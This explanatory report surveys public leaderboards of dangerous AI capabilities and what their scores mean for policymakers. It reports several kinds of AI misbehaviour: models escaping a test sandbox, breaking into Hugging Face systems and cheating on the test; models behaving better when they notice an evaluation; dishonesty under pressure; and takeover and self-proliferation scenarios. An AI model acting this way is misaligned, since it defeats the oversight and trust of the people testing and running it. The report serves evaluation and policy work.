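# Public leaderboards of dangerous AI capabilities: what they can and cannot tell policymakers

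## Dangerous-capability tests and the public pages that collect them

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI system can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding weaknesses in software or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. AI developers run these tests, often before they release a model, and so do government institutes, universities and non-profit organisations. A few outside groups gather the results on public web pages, or leaderboards, where readers can compare models or follow trends over time.

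### What counts as a dangerous capability

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes contributed to the paper. It defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of social and political order.

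| Capability | What a model that has it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find weaknesses in computer systems, write code that exploits them, and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, keep track of what to withhold, pass as a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs and get them to do things they would not otherwise do |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor can gain and use political influence among many others |
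| Weapons acquisition | Help someone get hold of existing weapons or build new ones, biological weapons included |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans of many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in public use, and act differently in each case |
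| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money, buy computing power and run other AI systems with it |

Most entries on the list are skills that a person could misuse directly, but situational awareness is there mainly because it would help an AI system with unintended goals evade its overseers. Shevlane and colleagues did not claim that the list was complete, and they left out general skills such as browsing the internet, even though those would help with nearly everything in the table. They expected the most dangerous situations to involve several capabilities at once, and noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one. A high score on one capability is therefore hard to interpret without the others.

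Deciding when an ordinary skill becomes a dangerous one takes judgement. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, whether a capability is dangerous depends on who is using the model. A clear explanation of uranium enrichment may be a good deal of help to a state that has centrifuges and fissile material, but it does little for someone who has neither.

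### From a task to a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses *evaluation* only for the whole measurement process, including the test conditions, grading and reporting. The distinction is useful because much of what determines a score lies outside the benchmark. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from Stanford University, is a good example because its tasks, code and settings are public.

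*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into practice systems to find a secret string of text, the flag. In one task, the model gets a copy of a practice server's files and a short instruction to capture the flag on that server. The files expose a username and password and contain a programming error in the check for one-time passcodes. A model that spots both can get in. The copy holds only a dummy flag, so the model has to carry out the attack on the server as well as understand it.

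A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to operate a computer. That software and its settings make up the *harness*. In the Cybench experiments, the harness sent the model the task, took a command from its reply, ran the command on a Linux machine, and added the output to the next prompt. The model could see only the original prompt and the last three rounds. The run ended after 15 rounds even if the model had not found the flag. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt at each task. In a follow-up with two of the models, the researchers allowed three attempts and counted the best. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned empty replies under the main experiment's common limit on output length, so the researchers gave it a limit about 16 times as high.

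A program graded each task, giving 1 if the model found the flag and 0 if not, and a model's score was its average over all 40 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 17.5%, or seven tasks, though later models have done far better. Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into smaller questions so that a model could earn partial credit. GPT-4o did best at finding the flag when guided by these questions, and o1-preview answered the largest share of them. Each of the three scoring rules therefore produced a different winner, so anyone who copies only one set of scores into a leaderboard is choosing which model comes first.

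Readers also need something to compare a percentage with, such as a *human baseline*, which is the result that people of stated expertise get on the same test. Cybench uses the time the first human team in the competition took to solve each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, no model in the 2024 experiment solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. Biology benchmarks more often use experts' scores. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the experts' accuracy on its text-only questions at 21.1%. A model score of 40% on those questions would be nearly double the experts' result, even though it would be a failing mark on a school exam.

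Test results also depend on how hard the testers try to get a model's best performance, for instance through better instructions, additional tools or further training. This effort is called *elicitation*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that weak elicitation hides abilities the model has, while elicitation tailored too closely to the test distorts the measurement. Shevlane and colleagues recall, for example, that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps improved its performance considerably. In the Cybench tests, some models refused the tasks on ethical grounds. Refusals became rare after the researchers added a line telling the model that it was a cybersecurity expert taking part in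 a challenge.

Testing has no natural stopping point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, says the right amount of effort depends on what a realistic adversary could achieve with the resources available to them. That is sensible, but it makes the decision to stop depend on a guess about adversaries rather than a technical question.

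Benchmarks also reach *saturation*, when leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, started with a mathematics benchmark called MATH Level 5 and added harder ones as models approached its ceiling. Saturation is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities because the tests stop distinguishing models just as the models become strong.

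Public pages report scores without explaining most of these choices. In April 2026, the Cybench entry on TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page consisted of a short description of cyber-offence, a score of 55%, the model name Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a note that there had been no update for six months.

### Questions and agent tasks

Cybench tests an *agent*, a model that uses tools to act over a series of steps. Many other benchmarks consist only of questions. One is ProtocolQA, which the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes. Each of its 82 questions is based on a published laboratory protocol with an error introduced by altering or omitting a step. The model reads what would go wrong and picks the fix from several options.

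Multiple-choice questions need a much simpler test harness than a simulated break-in does, but the harness can still lower a model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Some weak models have therefore scored about 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Testers can ask a model a great many questions, which is the practical advantage of question-based tests. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each, and found that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test. This is strong evidence about the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a person using o3 could do the laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* accordingly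 describes the same test as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Agent tasks come closer to showing that a model can complete a task from start to finish, but they are harder to run well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists the reliability of the agent, the design of the software around it and the set-up of the isolated test environment as extra difficulties.

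### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

Everything so far concerns *capability*, or what a model can do. *Propensity* is what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. A model may be skilled at breaking into computers but never do so unasked, while a less skilled model may disobey its instructions. Shevlane and colleagues wanted separate tests for the two and expected propensity to be harder to measure, because good behaviour in a test gives limited assurance about behaviour when the stakes are real.

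CSIS, citing OpenAI's preliminary account, reports that in July 2026 models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident showed both the capability to break in and the propensity to attempt it. A benchmark like Cybench cannot measure that propensity, because breaking in is the assigned task.

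*Safeguards* are measures that keep a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. Testers usually measure them by sending harmful requests and counting refusals. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the post introducing Concordia AI's monitoring platform, reports that on one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Another public page covers only safeguards, and FAR.AI presents it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

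Safeguards make capability harder to measure, because a model that refuses a question gets the same zero as a model that does not know the answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to find out which of the two caused a low score, and some developers keep versions of their models with weaker refusals for testing. The reasoning is that people with modest resources can often get around refusals, so tests should measure the underlying ability. A low biology score on a leaderboard may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer, and a score lowered by refusals is not reassuring if they are easy to get around.

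*Risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm. It depends not only on the model but also on who wants to do harm, what they already have, what they still lack and how well others can defend themselves. A test can get closer to measuring risk by measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. As a shortcut for decisions, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. This cautious rule deliberately leaves out how likely misuse is. Anyone who reads a capability score as a level of risk also leaves that out, perhaps without noticing.

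### How a number reaches a public page

Outsiders began to collect results because they were scattered across company reports in inconsistent formats. Some inconsistencies are small and easy to overlook. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 279 questions, many of which need images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a text-only subset of 107 questions, while the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* uses a text-only subset of 101. The six-question difference is unlikely to affect a comparison much, but readers would have to check both reports to learn that the scores come from slightly different tests.

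The organisations that collect these tests give similar reasons. Concordia AI argues in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that developers' assessments of their own models lack standardisation and independent verification, and that occasional tests by outsiders do not track change over time. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes that companies may run and score the same benchmark differently. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments, that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

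A public page collects scattered test results in one place. Whether those results are comparable depends on where they come from, and a page can get them in three ways.

The owner of the page can run the tests itself. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, does this for its AI Dashboard and advertises the results in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* as "apples-to-apples comparisons". Epoch AI runs some of its benchmarks itself, with the same documented settings for every model and up to 16 repetitions, and publishes records of most runs. This approach is the best for comparing models, but it costs money, and an outsider can test only the models it can access, so models that a company uses only internally stay off the page.

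A second option is to copy scores from the benchmark's maintainers, many of whom keep an official leaderboard. Epoch AI does this for tests that would be too expensive to repeat, and relies on the maintainers to verify results submitted by others. TakeOverBench, run by the campaign groups Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, also uses existing public benchmarks, which it has matched to the nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues. A copied score is only as recent as the maintainers' last run, so TakeOverBench shows how many months ago each benchmark was last updated.

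The remaining source is the model's developer, who publishes scores in a technical report around release. Developers know their models best and have deeper access than any outsider, which can improve their elicitation. They also have an interest in the outcome, and others cannot always reproduce what they did. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify them, because testers often do not report their prompts.

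## What the main leaderboards measure and how they are built

Leaderboards also differ in what they score. TakeOverBench, SecureBio's biology dashboard and Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub mainly report what models can do. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index and FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard report how models behave and how well their safeguards work. Concordia AI scores capability and safety separately, then combines them into one figure. A low score can therefore reflect either weak capabilities or strong safeguards, depending on the leaderboard.

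### Capability: TakeOverBench, SecureBio and Epoch AI

In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) announced the site on 22 January 2026 on behalf of its two owners, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI. The Observatory tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate, and PauseAI campaigns for a temporary pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Both want readers to come away worried, but the site's code is open and anyone can propose corrections.

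The owners went through dozens of public benchmarks, picked the one they thought most rigorous and relevant for each capability, and show the best score they know of. In April 2026 TakeOverBench listed these results:

| Capability | Benchmark and its task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons development | ChemBench: chemistry questions | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Biological weapons development | Virology Capabilities Test: troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
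| Cyber-offence | Cybench: capture-the-flag hacking tasks | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| AI development | MLE-bench: machine-learning competitions | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro, in an agent called PiEvolve |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon: how long a task an agent can complete | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench: predicting future events | 23% | GPT-5, given a human crowd's forecast |
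| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset: questions about the model itself and its circumstances | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay: steering a conversation partner into saying a secret word | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench: steps an AI would need to copy itself elsewhere | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The nine rows differ slightly from the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, because weapons acquisition has two rows and deception has none. Two of the records were set with outside help. Gemini 3 Pro scored its 61% inside an agent that another company, Fractal AI Research, had built around it, and GPT-5 had access to a human crowd's forecast when it made its own. The entries were between 4 and 13 months old at the time.

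The 12% for long-horizon planning cannot be interpreted without its scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. TakeOverBench converts this into a percentage by counting 40 hours as 100%, so 12% means a little under five hours. For the first week after launch, 100% meant 8 hours, and the same result would have appeared as 60%. The owners changed the scale after a commenter from METR objected that 8 hours of autonomy was not enough for a takeover and that METR's own provisional lower bound was 40.

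The site's owners also project each record forward. They fit an S-shaped curve to past records for tests with a maximum score, and an exponential curve to those for measures with no maximum. Every projection starts from the latest record, so in April 2026 the forecast for self-proliferation started from a result that nobody had updated for 13 months.

Unlike the other leaderboards, TakeOverBench links capabilities to four scenarios in which AI takes control. A takeover with weapons of mass destruction draws on seven capabilities, and a takeover through persuasion and manipulation draws on six. In the third scenario, AI systems in powerful positions collude, which draws on long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. In the fourth, an AI improves itself beyond human control. The site lists only AI development for this scenario, so it relies on a single benchmark, MLE-bench.

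The owners warn that some scores may not reflect the capability they are meant to measure and that experts may disagree about the scenarios. In the launch post, Otto asks how far away a takeover is but concedes that nobody knows where the "red lines" are, meaning how capable an AI would have to be for a given scenario to become possible. Without the red lines, a reader can see which scores are relevant to a scenario and whether they are rising, but not how close the scenario is. The Existential Risk Observatory has begun research on threat models with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute to fill part of this gap.

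SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, covers a much narrower field and runs the tests itself. Its "Trends in Biology" dashboard, released in June 2026, covers more than three years of models from nine companies and uses over a dozen measures. SecureBio runs its evaluations with identical configurations and computes all the scores through one standard pipeline.

The tests range from question sets to agent tasks. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a question set that SecureBio made with the Center for AI Safety. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists did on average, and it beat 94% of them individually on the same questions. ABC-Bench, the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, gives an AI agent practical biology work, including bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. *2025 in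 Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's aim as moving beyond whether a model knows biology to whether it adds meaningfully to someone's ability to do harm.

Refusals make models' scores harder to compare. In a separate report on a then-unreleased model, SecureBio used four question sets: the Virology Capabilities Test, similar tests of human pathology and molecular biology, and World Class Bio, which asks for very rare expert knowledge. On the pathology and molecular biology tests, two older models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better than the new model on those they answered. SecureBio therefore compared models on a "refusal-corrected" basis. This avoids counting refusals as lack of knowledge, but it can mislead if the questions a model answers are easier than those it refuses.

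At launch, SecureBio highlighted that frontier models had passed the human-expert baselines and that scores were still rising. The dashboard also includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the test results using the method of Epoch AI's general Capabilities Index. SecureBio reports how effective safeguards are with a measure called BioTIER, so readers can see a model's capabilities and safeguards side by side.

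Such pages can be cheap to start. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* records a grant of $18,550 in March 2025. Open Philanthropy had recommended it in the hope of making public conversation about AI's biological abilities more rigorous. SecureBio already had most of the tests, and the grant was for displaying results. A member of SecureBio's AI team showed a screenshot of the unfinished dashboard in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

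Open Philanthropy recommended much more, $212,510 over two years, for AI Risk Explorer, a project of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. It is a website with curated information about AI risk scenarios for policymakers and researchers. Its stated purpose is to improve policy decisions, so its audience is similar to that of the leaderboards, though it covers scenarios more than scores.

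Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub covers AI capabilities in general, not just dangerous ones. When Epoch AI chooses benchmarks run by others, it favours those that measure economically valuable work, so coding and mathematics feature heavily. The hub is relevant here because it is the most carefully documented of the general collections and several of its practices would improve the pages on dangerous capabilities.

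Epoch AI's most useful practice is keeping two databases, one for "internal runs", which it carried out itself, and one for "external runs", which it collected from others. Every external result comes with its source and a link. For most internal runs, readers can open a log that shows everything the model received and wrote and how the software scored each answer. Visitors have to pass a test that keeps bots out, because AI companies' data-gathering programs might otherwise collect the questions for training future models. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI shows logs only for the ten public questions.

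In its internal runs, Epoch AI leaves each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, at the developer's default and gives no general instructions beyond the task. The main chart shows an error band of one standard error on either side of the average. Epoch AI prioritizes leading models from the main companies, but also tracks the best models that anyone can download, models from outside the United States, and models for which it has an estimate of the computing power used in training. It tests only the chat versions, since these are what people use.

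Epoch AI is confident that its results are accurate but advises caution in interpreting them. A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, and small changes to the prompt sometimes change a score significantly. Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of the work, and dedicated grants and commissions fund some particular projects.

### Safeguards and behaviour: the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI

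The Center for AI Safety launched its AI Dashboard in late 2025 with separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. The text and vision leaderboards average five capability benchmarks each. The dashboard also follows progress towards three milestones of automation: artificial general intelligence, the full automation of remote work, and self-driving cars. None of this enters the Risk Index, for which the Center for AI Safety runs six tests:

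- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test measures how useful a model is in answering biology questions that could serve research or harm.
- Agent Red Teaming measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past its safeguards.
- Humanity's Last Exam – Miscalibration compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on difficult academic questions, to see whether it is overconfident.
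- MASK measures how easily pressure gets a model to give answers that are deliberately false.
- Machiavelli looks for strategic deception, including planning to exploit others, in text-based scenarios.
- TextQuests Harm measures how likely a model is to take intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games.

The Risk Index is the average of the six scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. In the first published results, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth on risk, although it had just taken first place on both the text and vision leaderboards.

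The name "Risk Index" overstates what the index covers. The Center for AI Safety also calls it a "risk capabilities index" in places, but most of the six tests concern propensity or safeguards, and none measures how well a model can break into a computer. The index is an average that weights each test equally, so overconfidence on exam questions counts as much as help with dual-use virology. A model could therefore improve its score by becoming better calibrated while remaining just as willing to help with dangerous biology. A score of 33.6 also doesn't represent a 33.6% probability of any outcome.

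MASK and Machiavelli will also make a model look more honest than it is in use if it behaves better when it recognises a test. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic's own audit found Claude Opus 4.5 safer than earlier models but somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks, with some tendency to be dishonest and to notice when it was being evaluated. Other models may have the same tendency, so this doesn't overturn the first-place ranking, but it is a reason to treat that ranking with caution.

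The Center's tests also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which assesses AI companies. The index includes "Center for AI Safety Benchmarks" among its indicators of safety performance, along with two indicators from Stanford University. If a company does well in both collections, its results partly reflect the same tests.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit in Berkeley, runs a leaderboard that measures only safeguards. It went online on 29 July 2026 with four models, all tested under identical conditions. The score is an estimate, in dollars, of what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, so a higher score means better protection. A universal jailbreak is defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

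*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the likely cost of finding one above $14,000. The estimate was under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $58 for Grok 4.5, for an attack that worked in every domain tested. These are the costs of searching with one set of tools, not market prices. FAR.AI adds that its headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort and that an expert could probably find many more vulnerabilities, so it calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the dollar amounts. Small errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain the more than hundredfold gap between Grok 4.5 and the two models above $14,000. But an estimate of $14,000 doesn't guarantee that a model is safe from a skilled attacker, and it is not much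 money for a criminal group or a state.

Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard made up of defences that some developers already use. Results below that standard count as inadequate. The Center for AI Safety's ranking has no such threshold.

### Capability and safety combined: Concordia AI

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 and described it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It covers models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It monitors four domains: cyber-offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, which is the danger that an AI system escapes human direction.

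In each domain, a model gets a Capability Score (higher is more capable) and a Safety Score (higher is safer). The safety side includes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and is honest. The Risk Index combines the two scores, so a strong model with good safeguards can have a lower index than a weaker model that answers every request.

Concordia AI also uses the two scores to mark a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Suppose model A scores 80 on capability and 40 on safety, and model B scores 70 and 60. B is off the frontier because A is both more capable and less safe. A third model scoring 90 and 70 would be on the frontier with A, since neither is both more capable and less safe than the other. Unlike the Risk Index, the frontier doesn't require anyone to decide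 how many points of safety make up for a point of capability.

In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index had risen over the year by 31% in cyber-offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Each figure compares the highest index that any model had reached by the end of the year with the highest at its start, so it can show a rise or no change but never a fall. This is a fair measure of the most dangerous model available, which is what matters if attackers pick the model that suits them, but it reveals little about the typical model. In the same report, the indices of the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax first rose and then declined in three of the four domains, while the indices of xAI's Grok in loss of control and Tencent's Hunyuan in biology rose sharply.

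The separate scores show more clearly what was behind the rise. In cybersecurity, the top score rose in a year from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of cyberattack knowledge, and from 25.0 to 40.0 on Cybench. TakeOverBench lists a Cybench score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that also appears in Concordia AI's biology results, so the two pages give different top scores for the same 40 tasks, probably because the test set-ups differed.

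In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols on a test called BioLP-Bench, and two did better than experts on scenarios about cloning DNA. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, GPT-5 came close to the human level, scoring 71.5 against 79. TakeOverBench, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio all use the Virology Capabilities Test, so their agreement about biology partly reflects that shared test. The BioLP-Bench and cloning results come from different tests, so they help to corroborate SecureBio's findings.

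Safeguards had not improved as fast as capabilities. Models that reason at length before answering had far higher Capability Scores than models that do not, but about the same Safety Scores. These reasoning models made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier. On one set of harmful biology requests, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused fewer than half. In chemistry, where capability had grown only slightly, refusal rates had hardly improved over the year. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and 20% scored below 60.

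Concordia AI bases its loss-of-control index partly on honesty, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities and intentions. It measures honesty with MASK, which the Center for AI Safety also uses. Only four models scored above 80, while 30% scored below 50. Honesty scores are a reasonable early warning sign, but they do not directly measure whether a model would escape human control. A 50% rise in the index does not mean that the chance of this happening has risen by 50%.

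Concordia AI found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were broadly on a par with closed ones in both capability and safety, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. But people who download a model can modify it, including its safeguards. This is a problem for any combined index. A good Safety Score describes an open-weight model as its developer released it, so safeguards that a determined user can remove still improve the model's index score.

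On 29 May, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026, with a headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in loss of control had stagnated. That would be a change from 2025, when protection against misuse looked poor nearly everywhere. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. On 12 August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This rise is much larger than the earlier ones of 17% to 50% over a whole year, but it came with the first update after version 2.0. Anyone who wants to quote it as a trend should first check whether version 2.0 calculates the index in the same way as version 1.

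### The same models at opposite ends

The table lists the main quantity on each page. Only two of the six pages present a lower number as safer, and on FAR.AI's leaderboard a higher number is better.

| Page | Who runs the tests | Main quantity | What a higher number means | Latest dated state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeOverBench | Others; the owners copy results | Best known score for each capability, in % | A more capable leading model | April 2026 |
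| SecureBio's dashboard | SecureBio | Scores on biology tests and a Bio Capabilities Index | A more capable model | June 2026 |
| Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub | Epoch AI and others, kept apart | Scores on general benchmarks | A more capable model | Undated |
| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | Center for AI Safety | Average of six tests of safeguards and behaviour, 0 to 100 | A less safe model | Late 2025 |
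| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, in dollars | A better-protected model | July 2026 |
| Concordia AI's platform | Concordia AI | Risk Index combining capability and safety, by domain | A more capable model, a less safe one, or both | August 2026 |

A model can look safe on one leaderboard and dangerous on another because they measure different things. The Center for AI Safety ranked Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model in late 2025, but in April 2026 it held three of the nine records on TakeOverBench, in biological weapons development, long-horizon planning and situational awareness. The same is true of model families. In Concordia AI's first report, the Claude and GPT families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains and were the only families that always scored above 80 on resistance to jailbreaks. Yet Claude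 and GPT models held seven of the nine TakeOverBench records, so someone who saw only that page would think they were the most dangerous models.

Both pictures can be accurate. Concordia AI's index better shows what an ordinary user can get from a model through the developer's own service, with safeguards in place. FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this still held for newer models from the same two companies in July 2026. A page like TakeOverBench is more informative about what the model could do for someone who had stolen a copy and removed the safeguards, or what it could do by itself inside the company that built it.

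## Three views of what these leaderboards are good for

The people who build these leaderboards and the people who criticise them mostly agree that the data are patchy, but they disagree about what to do. One view is that someone should publish whatever results exist now, despite the gaps. Another is that a leaderboard should show only results that one tester obtained in the same way for every model. The third is that a benchmark score does not measure risk, however careful the testing, and that the effort should go into studying how harm would come about. Several organisations hold parts of more than one view.

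### Publish what exists now

In the launch post for TakeOverBench, Otto says he thinks it is constructive to publish what researchers know, even though that knowledge is incomplete. He concedes that many leading benchmarks have no scores for the latest models and that academics have paid little attention to how an AI takeover would happen. He adds that even if researchers knew where the red lines were, they might not know how to measure them with benchmarks.

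One of his reasons is that gaps in testing are harder to ignore on a public page. His example is RepliBench, the self-proliferation test, which nobody had run for almost a year by January 2026. To press for new runs, TakeOverBench's owners count the months since each benchmark was last updated. In April, TakeOverBench still had no newer RepliBench score, though three months is a short time to expect new runs. Its ChemBench and MakeMeSay entries were equally old. A page that dropped old results would look more current, but its readers would not learn that the newest models had no public score for self-proliferation.

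Otto's other reason is political. He thinks public awareness is a key path to reducing existential risk, and cites a graph on which awareness rises from about 8% to 24%. He hopes that if it keeps rising, governments could agree on and enforce a global AI safety treaty. For that purpose, the direction of a score matters more than its exact value. A minister mainly needs to know that AI systems are getting better at hacking, not whether the best Cybench result is 50% or 55%. The site's owners asked 15 people with a technical background what it tracks, and almost all of them answered correctly, though policymakers may read it differently. Otto admits that the site's benefit is not obvious. When a reader asked whether companies would train their models to do well on the listed tests, he replied that they could do that without the site, and that better-informed policymakers were worth the risk.

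Publishing early also lets outsiders find mistakes. The best example is the change in TakeOverBench's time-horizon scale from 8 hours to 40. In the discussion under Otto's post, the contributor who had collected most of the data agreed that 8 hours was somewhat arbitrary and said he had missed METR's position. The commenter from METR called the 40-hour figure an initial guess at a warning threshold. The corrected scale therefore also rests on a guess, but readers can now see who made it and dispute it.

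Concordia AI's argument is less political. It wants to know what is driving the risks of leading models, whether those risks are rising or falling, and where safeguards are weakest. It considers neither companies' own reports nor occasional outside tests enough to answer these questions, so it publishes a regular series. It reasons that policymakers have to make decisions in the meantime and are better off with systematic data than without it. Unlike TakeOverBench's owners, Concordia AI runs the tests itself, so it also meets part of the demand for a common protocol.

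### Publish only results from one protocol

Leading models often score so close together that small differences in testing could decide which comes first. The Center for AI Safety reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.2 points on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in software. If the two models had worked with different tools, or if one had had more attempts, a gap that small would not show which was better. The Center's "apples-to-apples comparisons" are useful because identical conditions let a reader rule out the set-up as the cause, although the gap could still be due to chance.

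Because SecureBio keeps its configurations identical, a rise in scores over three years is also more likely to reflect better models than a change in settings. SecureBio expects its dashboard to show when a test saturates. On a chart compiled from many testers' results, scores could level off because the test is saturated or because the latest tester used a weaker harness.

Some advocates of independent auditing want to apply this discipline to every score a company publishes when it releases a model. Under one proposal, the company would give an outside auditor access to a nearly final version at least a week before release. The auditor would run the tests with a standard set-up and commit to publishing the results on release day. If the company thought its model worked best in a particular harness, the auditor could test it both ways and publish both numbers. Ideally, the auditors would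 be non-profits with several funders, so that no single funder could shut them down, and AI companies would have no seats on their boards.

These advocates compare their proposal with Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo did five months later. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. The comparison also addresses the worry that a standard protocol would go out of date as models change. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times and warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. An AI leaderboard could likewise warn readers not to compare scores from before and after a change to its harness.

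Independence also matters because a company's incentives can bias its self-reported scores in either direction, depending on the test. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) that a company arguably has an incentive to test too little for biological capabilities, or to under-report them, because a worrying result can oblige it to add safety measures. With coding benchmarks, a company has the opposite incentive, since a high score helps to sell the model. A reader therefore cannot correct for company bias by marking down all self-reported scores.

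Under a strict protocol, a leaderboard has to leave out anything its owner cannot access or afford to test. Ho and Berg add that a company may find it simpler to run tests in-house than to involve outsiders. Supporters of a single protocol generally accept these gaps because they would rather leave a cell empty than publish a number that invites a false comparison.

### Study how harm would happen

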